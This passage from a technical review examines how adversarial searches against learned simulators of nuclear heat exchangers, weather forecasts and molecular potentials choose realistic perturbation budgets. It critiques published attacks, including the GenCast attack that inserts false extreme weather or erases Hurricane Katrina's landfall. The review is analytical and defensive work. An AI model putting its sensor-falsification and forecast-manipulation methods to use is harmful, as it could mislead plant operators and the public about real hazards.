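Training against such perturbations, together with a penalty described below, kept the protected network's error to 4.3 percent on the heat problem and 4.5 percent on the string at the larger budget. These figures are favourable to the defence, because Huang and colleagues computed the test perturbations against the unprotected network and reused them on all the models.

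Their penalty and their training attack both rely on the residual, the amount by which a prediction violates the governing equation. For a linear equation $Au = Ba$ with input $a$ and exact solution $u$, write $E(a)$ for the network's error and $r(a)$ for its residual. Since $r(a) = A\,E(a)$, two inputs satisfy

$$E(a_2) - E(a_1) = A^{-1}\bigl(r(a_2) - r(a_1)\bigr).$$

If $A^{-1}$ is not large, a residual that changes little between inputs therefore guarantees that the error also changes little. Near a resonance, $A^{-1}$ is large, so a search guided by the residual can miss states where the residual is tiny but the error is large. Huang and colleagues include such a case, the Helmholtz equation for vibrations, and use the band-limited budget for it.

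A band limit would remove the zigzags and is probably the better restriction for a rod or a string with smooth inputs. In the turbulence experiments, however, it would hide the early stage of the failure, which appears at small scales. The baseline's one-step error is 304 percent of the true signal at wavenumber 40, close to the highest wavenumbers that dealiasing keeps, and the rollouts that blow up early develop grid-scale structure while their large eddies are still in place.

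## A nuclear reactor surrogate: keeping each input within its operating range

The most familiar restriction gives each input its own range and lets the search choose any value within it. Engineers know these ranges from instrument limits and design documents, so the rule requires no extra computation. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, March 2026) applies this restriction to learned simulators of nuclear cooling equipment and argues that it keeps every attack physically possible.

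In *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*, Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) have in mind digital twins, models that run alongside a plant on its live sensor readings. They explain that radiation and cramped spaces keep instruments out of some of the places that matter most for safety, so a network estimates conditions there from measurements at the boundary.

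The attacked networks simulate a heat exchanger, a rectangular channel with a heated wall, rather than a reactor core. Their 102 inputs are the fluid's speed and temperature at the inlet and the heat flux (the power entering per square metre of wall) at 100 points along the channel. The networks predict the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. A network takes about 2 milliseconds per case, while the reference solver, a commercial flow program, takes 45 to 90 minutes.

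### A search without gradients

The attacker can overwrite some readings before they reach the network, changing at most 10 of the 102 numbers. The attacker knows what each input measures and its usual range, and can run the network but cannot see its weights or gradients.

The search uses differential evolution, which improves a population of guesses by combining them. Each guess lists the inputs to overwrite and their new values, in standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the best guess so far is "input 98, value 0.4". The algorithm draws two others at random, "input 90, value −0.2" and "input 95, value 0.3", multiplies their difference, (−5, −0.5), by a random factor such as 0.8, and adds the result to the best guess, which gives "input 94, value 0". The new guess replaces the one it competes with if it scores higher. With ten altered inputs, 400 guesses evolve for up to 150 generations,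 which takes about 60,000 runs of the network and five minutes.

Roy and colleagues score an attack by dividing Sun's $\mathcal{L}_1$ by the size of the original output. They call this score an error and count an attack as successful when the error exceeds 30 percent. They attacked all 310 test cases on four architectures, whose ordinary test errors are between 1.3 and 1.5 percent.

| Architecture | Success, 1 altered input | Success, 3 altered | Success, 10 altered | Largest change |
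|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 37.0% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 62.8% |

Random changes within the same ranges rarely passed 30 percent. For S-DeepONet with three altered inputs, they did so in 1 percent of cases.

To explain the differences, Roy and colleagues measure how strongly the output responds to each input, call that sensitivity $s_i$, and compute an effective number of sensitive inputs,

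$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i s_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

The score equals 1 if only one input matters and 102 if all matter equally. MIMONet and NOMAD score about 32, so changing a few inputs exploits only part of their sensitivity. S-DeepONet scores about 4. It reads the flux profile one point at a time, and the last few points have the most influence on its summary of the profile. POD-DeepONet scores 1.02 but responds weakly overall, and it can only build its output from 32 fixed patterns per field.

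### The argument from ranges

The search can set each input only to values within one standard deviation of its training mean. This keeps the inlet speed between 4.25 and 4.77 m/s, inside the design range of 4 to 5, the temperature between 275.4 and 309.4 K, inside 263 to 323, and the heat flux between 6,285 and 18,891 W/m², inside an envelope of 0 to 20,000. Roy and colleagues conclude that the altered inputs are realizable operating conditions, lie in the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of training examples), and would pass standard anomaly checks.

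The flux figures do not fit together. Every training profile is half a sine wave,

$$q(z) = q_{\max}\,\sin(\pi z/H),$$

where $z$ is the distance along the channel, $H$ its length, and the peak $q_{\max}$ is drawn evenly from 8,000 to 20,000 W/m². Such profiles average about 8,900, but the stated mean is 12,588, which would require almost every peak to be at the maximum. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and the comparison with the envelope depends on them.

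The larger problem would remain even if the figures were correct. A single number, the peak, sets all 100 flux values. Suppose we overwrite two points of a profile with a peak of 14,000, using values from the permitted range. Dividing a reading by the sine at its position gives the peak that would produce it.

| Position along the wall | Sine | Original flux (W/m²) | Altered flux (W/m²) | Peak implied by altered profile |
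|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 0.5 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| Middle | 1 | 14,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Five sixths | 0.5 | 7,000 | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| Next to last point | 0.032 | 444 | 6,285 | 198,000 |

Every altered value is in range, but no half sine passes through all four. Any attack that changes the flux has the same problem, because at least 90 flux points keep their original values. Those points fix the peak of the half sine and therefore every other value, so any changed value is wrong. Similarly, the pendulum's $x$ and $y$ coordinates can each be 0.9 m, but the two together would need a rod 1.27 m long.

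The claim about the convex hull therefore fails, because a weighted average of half sines is also a half sine. The argument about the anomaly check fails too. Roy and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an input is in units of the data's own spread, and argue that each altered value adds at most 1 to the squared distance. That holds only if the inputs vary independently. In these data, the fluxes at one sixth and five sixths of the length are always equal. If each sensor had random noise of 100 W/m², the two readings would typically differ by about 141 W/m². The altered profile makes them differ by 11,000 W/m², or 78 standard deviations, so a detector that accounted for the correlations would flag it. Elsewhere, Roy and colleagues suggest physics-based detectors for inputs that are "individually plausible but jointly inconsistent".

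The permitted range is also the same at every point of the wall, because all 100 points share one mean and one standard deviation. Near the ends, where the attacks on S-DeepONet cluster, training fluxes are close to zero, so any value the search is allowed to use is a large jump. At the next-to-last point, for example, no profile in the stated family exceeds about 635 W/m², but the search must use at least 6,285 W/m².

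Keeping each variable within its range therefore does not ensure that the values are physically realizable together. An input outside the training family may still be possible, since a wall can be heated unevenly, and the flow solver would probably accept a jagged profile as a boundary condition. But the points are about a centimetre apart, and conduction in a metal wall would smooth out a tenfold jump between neighbouring points.

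### Which of the reported errors are errors

An attack that changes only the inlet speed or temperature stays inside the family of training inputs, since the training data vary both independently of the flux. When one input was altered, all successful attacks on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed only the speed or temperature, as did 79 percent of those on S-DeepONet. Such an input is an ordinary operating condition, much like the test cases, on which the networks are about 1.5 percent wrong. Unless the search found rare inputs on which the networks do badly, most of the reported 25 to 29 percent error is the correct response to a faster or slower flow. Roy and colleagues stress that the outputs of all successful single-input attacks passed a standard check for unusual values, as expected if those outputs are correct predictions for ordinary conditions. With three altered inputs, 0 to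 28 percent passed.

The flux attacks on S-DeepONet look different. About half of the successful three-input attacks on it changed only flux values, and the output moved by 43 percent on average. POD-DeepONet's output barely depends on the flux, yet its test error is 1.52 percent, so the flux hardly affects pressure and velocity across the training family, even though the total heat varies by a factor of 2.5. Raising the last three points to the top of their range adds only about 6 percent to the total heat of a profile with a 14,000 peak. The real flow is unlikely to change by 43 percent in response, so these attacks probably expose genuine failures of the surrogate, though at inputs that no state like those in training would produce. A few dozen solver runs on the altered profiles, taking a few days of computing, would have shown whether the failures are genuine.

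Roy and colleagues repeat this confusion when they interpret one of their theorems. They prove that as a network's outputs and derivatives approach those of the true system, its response to the worst single-input change approaches the true system's. They take this as proof that accuracy implies vulnerability, but a simulator that responds exactly as the system does has no error under $\mathcal{L}_3$.

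### A false reading need not be a possible state

Roy and colleagues have a good reply to the objection about half sines. Their attacker changes the data but not the plant, and a corrupted reading can reach the simulator without describing a possible reactor state. The set $U$ should then contain realizable measurements, meaning all readings that could arrive at the simulator's input, whether from a possible state, a broken instrument or tampering. If someone can overwrite individual flux values, every jagged profile in the attack belongs to this set. The threat has precedents. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025) cites the 2014 attacks on the operator Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, and gives an example in which fake temperature readings lead a system to reduce coolant flow unnecessarily.

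The reply changes what counts as the right answer. If only the reading is false, the plant is still in state $\mathbf{x}$ and the correct prediction is $G(\mathbf{x})$. That makes $\mathcal{L}_2$ the proper measure, and the attack's score approximates it well, because the clean prediction is within about 1.5 percent of the truth. But part of this error has nothing to do with the network:

$$\lVert F(\mathbf{x}+\delta) - G(\mathbf{x})\rVert \le \lVert F(\mathbf{x}+\delta) - G(\mathbf{x}+\delta)\rVert + \lVert G(\mathbf{x}+\delta) - G(\mathbf{x})\rVert .$$

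The second term on the right is the error the reference solver would make if given the false reading. It is probably most of the total when the inlet speed is falsified, and a better simulator would not reduce it. The first term probably accounts for most of the error in the flux attacks on S-DeepONet.

Joint consistency also matters if the attacker wants to stay hidden. *BALLAST* (2026), a proposed defence for industrial control systems, includes a monitor that compares the change in a tank's volume with the flow in and out. It catches crude false readings but, according to its designers, misses an attacker who knows the balance equation and falsifies both the readings and the command logs. Attackers may not need to know much, since *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites work by Albustami and Taha on water networks in which attacks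 that respected hydraulic conservation lasted for long periods and required knowledge only of the targeted sensors.

If the plant computes the flux profile from a power setting, a corrupted setting rescales all 100 values, and the profile is still a half sine.

A search for hidden attacks could replace each altered profile with the nearest half sine, much as the turbulence search projected its perturbations onto divergence-free fields. This would nearly erase the flux attacks, since raising the next-to-last reading from 444 to 18,891 moves the best-fitting peak only from 14,000 to 14,012. The search would also miss every failure at a real profile of another shape, such as that of a wall with a dead heating section.

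Restricting the search to these ranges also misses real failures. A dead sensor often reads zero, but the search cannot set the flux to zero because the permitted range starts at 6,285. It also cannot set the inlet speed from 4.0 to 4.25 or from 4.77 to 5.0 m/s, although these intervals make up 48 percent of the design range. For everyday faults without an attacker, it would be better to base the limits on the instruments' known error, as in weather forecasting.

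### Training on attacked inputs

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, April 2026) proposes a defence and tests it on Burgers' equation instead of the heat exchanger. The attack adds one smooth bump to a starting field sampled at 64 points. Differential evolution chooses the bump's position and its height, which can be between −0.3 and 0.3. Burgers' equation accepts any such field, so the problem with half sines does not arise. The attack now targets the score $\mathcal{L}_3$, again in relative form.

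The defence combines training in rounds with a denoiser. In each round, a search finds inputs where the network does badly, the solver computes the true answers for them, and the network trains on these together with ordinary fields. If the error on clean fields grows by more than a tenth, the next round contains more ordinary fields. The denoiser, placed in front of the network, passes the 64 input numbers through a layer of 32 and blends the result with the original. Every method could use 600 solver runs.

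| Training data | Denoiser | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth fields only | No | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| 60% with random bumps | No | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Smooth fields only | Yes | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Attacked inputs, in rounds | No | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Attacked inputs, in rounds | Yes | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The gains are large, and the clean error fell too. But the last row cannot show a worst case, because its error under attack is lower than its clean error. The search can choose a bump of height zero, so a thorough search on the same inputs would find at least the clean error. Either the two columns use different inputs or the search was maximizing something other than the reported score. Roy and colleagues also note that each figure comes from a single run and that they used the same kind of attack for training and testing.

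The two parts of the defence make opposite assumptions about whether a bump is real. Training on the solver's answer for the perturbed field assumes that it is, which is right for an unusual state. Removing the bump with a denoiser assumes a false reading, so the correct answer is the one for the undisturbed field. The test always assumes the bump is real, so it does not measure protection against the falsified sensors that motivated the March attack.

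## Weather forecasting: keeping perturbations within observation error

Weather services keep close track of how wrong their instruments are, because every forecast depends on it. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere, so a forecast starts from an estimate of its current state, which meteorologists call the analysis. A procedure known as data assimilation builds the analysis from two imperfect sources: new observations, and a short forecast from the previous analysis (the background). For a single temperature with background $x_b$ and reading $y$, it minimizes

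$$J(x) = \frac{(x-x_b)^2}{\sigma_b^2} + \frac{(x-y)^2}{\sigma_o^2},$$

where $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$ are the typical sizes of the background error and the observation error. If the background is 10 °C with an error of 1 °C, and a thermometer with an error of 2 °C reads 13 °C, the analysis is 10.6 °C, with a remaining uncertainty of about 0.9 °C.

That uncertainty gives an adversarial search a natural perturbation budget. A change of 0.1 °C is too small to distinguish from noise, and it produces an analysis that the forecaster might have received anyway. If a learned simulator turns so small a change into a false hurricane, it fails on an input that could occur in practice. As with the reactor's sensors, the budget describes realizable measurements more than realizable states.

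Size is only part of what makes an analysis ordinary, because the atmosphere's variables depend on one another. Away from the equator and the ground, the force from the Earth's rotation nearly cancels the force from pressure differences. If $Z$ is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, the northward wind $v$ satisfies

$$f\,v \approx g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial x},$$

with $x$ pointing east, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $f$ about 0.0001 per second in middle latitudes. A band of air 500 km wide that moves north 1 m/s faster therefore needs an extra height difference of about 5 m across it. If a perturbation changes the wind and leaves the heights alone, a numerical solver will still run from the result, but the real atmosphere would shed much of the imbalance as waves within hours.

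### A noise budget for GenCast

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, a Google network that they describe as the leading AI forecasting system of the time. The attacker can alter satellite data and knows the network's weights, which Google has published. The search changes the two most recent states, $\mathbf{X}^t$ and $\mathbf{X}^{t-1}$, to push the forecast two days later toward a chosen goal, such as high wind over London:

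$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{A}\bigl(f(\mathbf{X}^t+\delta^t,\ \mathbf{X}^{t-1}+\delta^{t-1})\bigr)\quad\text{with}\quad \mu_v = 0,\ \ \sigma_v \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every variable } v .$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, $\mathcal{A}$ is smallest when the goal is met, and $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the perturbation to variable $v$ over the whole globe. After every step, the search restores both conditions with the projection

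$$\Pi_\epsilon(\delta) = (\delta - \mu_v)\cdot\frac{\min(\epsilon,\sigma_v)}{\sigma_v},$$

which subtracts the average change and shrinks the rest if it is too large.

The gradient is hard to compute because GenCast is a diffusion model. It produces each 12-hour step by starting from random noise and removing the noise in 40 stages, guided by the two previous states. A two-day forecast therefore takes 160 stages, too many to backpropagate through. Earlier attacks on diffusion models picked one random noise level and removed all the noise from there in a single stage. Imgrund and colleagues use two stages per forecast step. They draw one level from the noisier half of the schedule and one from the cleaner half, start from noise at the first level, reduce it to the second, and then remove the rest. This cuts the network evaluations for a two-day forecast from 160 to eight. Each of the 50 search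 steps draws new levels and new noise, so the perturbation cannot depend on a single draw.

To set $\epsilon$, they note that about 100 satellites feed the European forecasting centre's analysis, so an average satellite accounts for more than 1 percent of the observation error. Observation error is usually larger than background error, so they use the background error as a safe lower bound on it and allow a noise increase of 0.25 percent. They estimate the background error from GenCast's one-step forecasts. They tested 100 populous places, each on a random date in 2022, and defined an extreme as a deviation in the top 1 percent.

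| Goal | Noise increase needed for an extreme | Change at the 0.25% limit | Effect left with the simpler gradient | Detected by a variance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s | 59% | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 72% | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm | 34% | 0.20% |

The attack could also hide real disasters from forecasts. Applied two and a half days ahead, it removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast for the target region and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. It also removed the 2006 European heat wave, but overshot, so the forecast showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea.

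The percentages are noise levels, although Imgrund and colleagues sometimes describe them as the share of measurements changed. The search may alter every value on the globe. The meaning of the noise level is uncertain, but it more likely refers to the growth of the total noise than to the size of the perturbation relative to $\sigma_b$. A level of 0.25 percent would then mean a perturbation of about 7 percent of $\sigma_b$. If the perturbation were instead 0.25 percent of $\sigma_b$, it would raise the total variance by about 6 parts in a million, because independent errors add as squares. With some 5 million values, random variation in the measured variance is about 600 parts in a million, so the test would fire at its false-positive rate whatever the goal, but the reported rates differ fifteenfold.

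Under either reading of the budget, the change to each value is small, but the changes add up along one direction. If noise is independent, as the test assumes, ordinary errors move the state by about one $\sigma_b$ along any fixed direction. The attack moves it $(\epsilon/\sigma_b)\sqrt{N}$ times as far, where $N$ is the number of values. This factor is about 6 under the smaller reading and about 160 under the larger. The failures found are therefore much more relevant to tampering than to everyday instrument noise. A defender who sees an alarming forecast could also run the attack for that place and check whether the analysis is displaced in the direction it returns, which is a far more sensitive test than one of total variance.

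The projection treats each variable separately, so it does not keep wind consistent with pressure. In the Katrina test, the attack targeted only wind and the predicted pressure changed with it, which suggests that GenCast's outputs are consistent but is no evidence about the altered inputs. The attack also changes the analysis directly, whereas a false satellite reading would first pass through data assimilation. Assimilation spreads each correction over neighbouring places and variables according to how their errors usually correlate, which would remove some perturbations. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but expect it to disappear with networks that forecast straight from raw observations.

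### Patches and smoothness on FourCastNet

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, based their limits on what a meteorologist might notice. Their method, WAAPO, attacks FourCastNet and minimizes

$$\lVert \phi_T(\mathbf{Z}_0+\delta) - t_{\text{adv}}\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{t,n}\Bigl[\lambda_{\infty,n}\max\bigl(0,\lVert(\mathbf{Z}_t)_n\rVert_\infty-\epsilon_n\bigr) + \lambda_{\text{TV},n}\max\bigl(0,\text{TV}((\mathbf{Z}_t)_n)-\tau_n\bigr)\Bigr],$$

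where $\phi_T$ is the forecast at time $T$, $t_{\text{adv}}$ the weather the attacker wants it to show, and $(\mathbf{Z}_t)_n$ the field of variable $n$ at time $t$. The penalties discourage extreme values and roughness, which TV measures by adding up the differences between neighbouring points. After each step, a projection sets $\delta$ to zero outside a chosen set of variables and a chosen region.

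The goal of the experiments was to make a one-day forecast resemble the weather predicted for day five. Changing only the air temperature 2 m above the ground worked nearly as well as changing all 20 variables. Limiting the change to a patch of 200 by 300 grid points over South America also limited the effect to that area, but the forecast there did not match the target, perhaps because the network mixes information between regions.

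None of these terms caps the size of $\delta$. The limits $\epsilon_n$ apply to the fields themselves and are supposed to be each variable's maximum over a five-day forecast, but 19 of the 20 published values are below 0.00001, far too small to be those maxima. Arif and colleagues compare the perturbations with random noise of 0.3 standard deviations, which FourCastNet tolerates. The temperature attack's perturbation is 0.565 times the overall size of that noise, and the patch attack's is 0.105 times.

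Those ratios spread the change over all 20 variables and the whole globe. The temperature attack changes only one of the variables, so the typical change in that variable is $0.565 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.76$ standard deviations. A standard deviation of global surface temperature is about 21 °C, so the typical change is about 16 °C. The same calculation gives about 12 °C inside the patch. Both changes are far larger than thermometer error, so neither attack stays within an observation-error budget.

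Leaving related variables, such as wind and surface pressure, unchanged is a physical defect of the attack, though Arif and colleagues present it as a strength. If the search warmed the air near the ground by 16 °C and left the air 1.5 km above unchanged, the difference between the two levels would grow from the usual 10 °C or so to about 26 °C. Air cools by about 15 °C as it rises that far, so the warmed air would still be some 11 °C warmer than its new surroundings. It would rise at once, and the state would not last. A smooth temperature map does not reveal this instability.

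### Penalties on wavelet components

Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, split the input into smooth and fine parts and make changes to the fine parts cheaper. In the simplest case, two neighbouring readings $a$ and $b$ become a smooth part $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and a detail part $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. If the readings are 20 and 22 °C, a change to the detail part alone might give 19.5 and 22.5 °C, with the same average. Doing this in time, latitude and longitude yields eight components. The search solves

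$$\min_{\mathbf{C}'}\ \mathcal{L}_f\bigl(\hat{\mathbf{Y}}', g(\mathbf{X}')\bigr) + \lambda\sum_{\mathbf{f}}\omega^{\mathbf{f}}\lVert\mathbf{C}^{\mathbf{f}}-\mathbf{C}'^{\mathbf{f}}\rVert_2 \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{X}'\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_f$ measures the distance between the forecast $g(\mathbf{X}')$ and the attacker's target $\hat{\mathbf{Y}}'$, and $\mathbf{C}^{\mathbf{f}}$ are the values of component $\mathbf{f}$. The weights $\omega^{\mathbf{f}}$ are 0.8 for components that alternate in one dimension, 0.5 for two and 0.2 for three. The fully smooth component carries no penalty, and the search apparently leaves it alone.

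The wavelet terms are therefore penalties, and the only hard limit is $\epsilon = 2.5$ standard deviations per value, or about 53 °C for the global temperatures in ERA5, the European archive of past analyses. The average change to those temperatures was 0.0087 standard deviations, or 0.18 °C, which is well within instrument error, but the largest change could exceed that error.

FABLE ranked first in 11 of 20 comparisons across four datasets and five measures. On ERA5 temperatures, the simpler attack ALA made changes 2.4 times larger than FABLE's, but its error in the target region was 0.63, against 3.05 for FABLE. Deng and colleagues judge realism by how much an attack alters the similarity between neighbouring places and between successive times. In one test, a penalty ten times heavier than the one they chose cut the spatial disturbance from 0.064 to 0.0075 and raised the error in the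 target region by only 17 percent, so their setting gave up much realism for a small gain in accuracy.

These measures compare a perturbed map with its original and involve no physics. The tests cannot produce inconsistent wind and pressure because each attacked network takes a single variable, and Deng and colleagues call consistency across variables a key remaining challenge. But even a single variable can be subject to a physical law. One of their ERA5 variables is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, which depends only on the date, the hour and the latitude. Every altered value is therefore wrong, as with the reactor's half sines. Forecasters compute this quantity rather than measure it, so instrument error could not explain an altered value.

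The preference for alternating changes is the opposite of Huang and colleagues' band-limited budget. Alternating changes resemble independent instrument errors, so they suit a search for false readings. Smooth changes are better for a search over unusual states of the atmosphere, as they were for the heated rod.

### What the reference solver would do

Meteorologists were looking for the worst starting error in their own numerical models long before anyone attacked a learned simulator. In 2003, Mu Mu and colleagues introduced the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation,

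$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\beta}\ \lVert G_T(\mathbf{x}+\delta) - G_T(\mathbf{x})\rVert ,$$

where $G_T$ runs the numerical model forward to time $T$. This is the objective $\mathcal{L}_1$ with the solver in place of the network. It measures how strongly the modelled atmosphere amplifies an error, which helps researchers to judge how far ahead they can predict an El Niño, or where extra observations before a typhoon would help most.

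All three attacks on weather networks lack this baseline, because their objectives contain no solver. If a numerical model also produced a hurricane from the altered analysis, the network's forecast would be right and the attack would not have exposed an error. This is unlikely for GenCast, because forecasting centres have long started some ensemble members from perturbations chosen to grow quickly, and two-day forecasts do not usually diverge by 25 °C as a result. Running a numerical model from a few of the attacked states would show whether it agrees with the network.

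The older practice also measures the size of perturbations more carefully. Researchers often use energy, which lets them compare changes in wind and temperature. A 1 m/s change in wind has an energy of 0.5 joules per kilogram, and a 1 °C change in temperature has about 1.7. Energy grows with the square of the change, so WAAPO's typical 16 °C perturbation has about as much energy as a 29 m/s change in wind. Some studies use simplified models that derive the wind from the pressure field, so the two are always balanced.

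In a full model, a search can measure size with the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ of background-error covariances, which records how errors in different variables go together:

$$\delta^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{B}^{-1}\delta \le \beta^2 .$$

Suppose wind errors and errors in the matching height difference have a correlation of 0.9. A covariance budget limits $\delta^\top \mathbf{B}^{-1}\delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\mathbf{B}$ is the error covariance. This quantity is $2/1.9 \approx 1.05$ when both variables change by one standard deviation in the same direction, and $2/0.1 = 20$ when they change by that amount in opposite directions. The GenCast budget treats the two perturbations as equal. A covariance budget would remove many false alarms caused by unbalanced perturbations, but $\mathbf{B}$ usually describes ordinary weather, and the variables are related differently around a hurricane.

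Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, use much the same computation to create storms. They used gradient descent through a differentiable weather model to find small changes to the starting state that turned Hurricane Fiona (2022), which had moved north over the Atlantic, into a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012). The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal regard it as a plausible storm, whereas Imgrund and colleagues regard their own result as a forecasting error.

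### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the record does not contain it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created artificial gray swans by removing storms from FourCastNet's training data, which covered 1979 to 2015. They identified strong storms by low sea-level pressure and trained five networks on each version of the data. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

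| Samples removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, sparing Category 3–5 storms | About the same |
| All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (roughly Category 3–5) | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| The same, only in the North Atlantic | Atlantic storms much better than with all removed |
| The same, only in the Western Pacific | Pacific storms much better; 3 of 13 as good as with full data |

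For Hurricane Lee (2023), nearly all of the 255 forecasts from networks trained on the full data fell below 970 hPa. In every forecast from networks trained without the strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then stayed above 980 hPa for five days. When a forecast started from an already intense storm, the network predicted that it would weaken, apparently toward the strengths seen in training. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming numerically unstable.

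The usual scores did not reveal this failure. All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, and the network trained without strong storms did as well as the others on weak storms. Its training data even included pressures below 988 hPa, from mid-latitude storms, but these did not help because such storms draw their energy from a different source and combine pressure and wind differently. Checking that each variable was within its training range would not have flagged the Category 5 storms as unfamiliar.

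For the network trained without strong storms, a search limited to training-like states would have excluded all 20 test storms, though all of them really happened. Perturbing the training data within observation error would not have reached them either, because getting from 988 to 970 hPa takes a change of 18 hPa and a good barometer errs by less than 1 hPa. A search that started from later analyses containing the storms would find the failure before perturbing anything, provided it compared the forecast with the solver or the real outcome. An attack on $\mathcal{L}_1$ might even have made this network look robust, since the network tends to forecast moderate storms when given strong ones.

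A physical constraint would have kept the storms in. Near a cyclone's centre, above the layer of air slowed by the ground, the pressure force balances the rotation force and the centrifugal force together:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV ,$$

where $V$ is the wind around the centre and $r$ the distance from it. For a wind of 60 m/s at 50 km in the tropics, the height of a pressure surface must rise by about 7.6 m per kilometre outward. The Category 5 storms in ERA5 obey this relation. FourCastNet's forecasts do not within about 200 km of the centre, even with the full training data. Since the fully trained network still forecasts the storms fairly well, the lack of balance alone cannot explain the failure of the other. It does mean that a search over balanced states would miss inputs that the network feeds itself in a rollout, much as the turbulence simulator soon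 produced flows with divergence.

The weakness extends beyond one network and one kind of storm. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which a place broke its 1979–2017 record for the month, including 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi were mostly more accurate than the European centre's physics-based model across all weather, but less accurate on the records at nearly all forecast lengths. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the event exceeded the record.

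Better training data can move this limit. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, whose developers added a worldwide database of past cyclones to the usual training analyses. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as good as forecasts that leading operational models made at least a day later. This is consistent with the removal experiment, in which the network had no comparable storms to learn from.

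Newer networks may also handle the relationship between wind and pressure better than FourCastNet did. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones and three recent models that predict a range of outcomes. The versions adapted to the European centre's operational analyses reproduced the relationship in those analyses, but their storm intensities stayed close to those in ERA5. A check on this relationship alone could therefore accept a storm with the wrong intensity.

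## Interatomic potentials: weighting the search by energy

Chemists can take their restriction from a physical law. A molecule at a steady temperature $T$ keeps changing shape, and the probability of finding it in a shape with energy $E$ is proportional to

$$e^{-E/kT}.$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, and $kT$ is roughly the energy that heat makes available to each kind of motion. At room temperature $kT$ is about 0.6 kcal/mol, while breaking a single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 85 kcal/mol. A shape 1 kcal/mol above the most stable one is about five times less likely, and one 10 kcal/mol above it is about 20 million times less likely. An adversarial search can use these probabilities as its prior, whereas learned density models in other fields must estimate theirs from examples.

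The learned simulators in this section are interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms from their elements and positions. The force on each atom is the negative gradient of that energy with respect to the atom's position. A simulation moves the atoms under these forces for a short time step, typically half a femtosecond, and then calls the network again, so a rollout of five picoseconds takes 10,000 steps. The reference solver is usually density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that can take hours for a geometry the network handles in milliseconds. The methane network, one of the five scientific networks that Zhang, Song and their team attacked, was an interatomic potential.

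The energies of all possible geometries form a landscape. Stable shapes lie in its valleys, and a chemical reaction crosses a pass from one valley to another. A simulation driven by heat stays in the valleys nearly all the time, so training data taken from it contain few geometries near the passes. A network trained on this data can therefore have a tiny average error and still get a reaction badly wrong.

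### Trading energy against disagreement

Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021) introduced the energy-weighted search in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*. They wanted to find geometries where a potential is unreliable without running long simulations or calling DFT at every search step. They used disagreement among several networks as a stand-in for the error. Networks trained from different random weights on different parts of the data should agree where the data determine the answer, and they often differ elsewhere. If five networks predict 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for a force, the variance is 0.005. If they predict 3, −1, 0, 2 and 1, the average is the same but the variance is 2.5.

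The search moves the atoms of a known geometry $X$ by a displacement $\delta$ and maximizes

$$p(X_\delta)\,\sigma_F^2(X_\delta),\qquad p(X_\delta)=\frac{1}{Q}\,e^{-\bar E(X_\delta)/kT},$$

where $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of the predicted forces, averaged over atoms and directions, and $\bar E$ is the average energy that the networks predict. $Q$ is a sum of the same exponentials over the training data. It stays constant during a search, so it has no influence on where the maximum lies. The whole procedure is a loop:

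1. Train several networks (five in all the experiments) on different splits of the same data.
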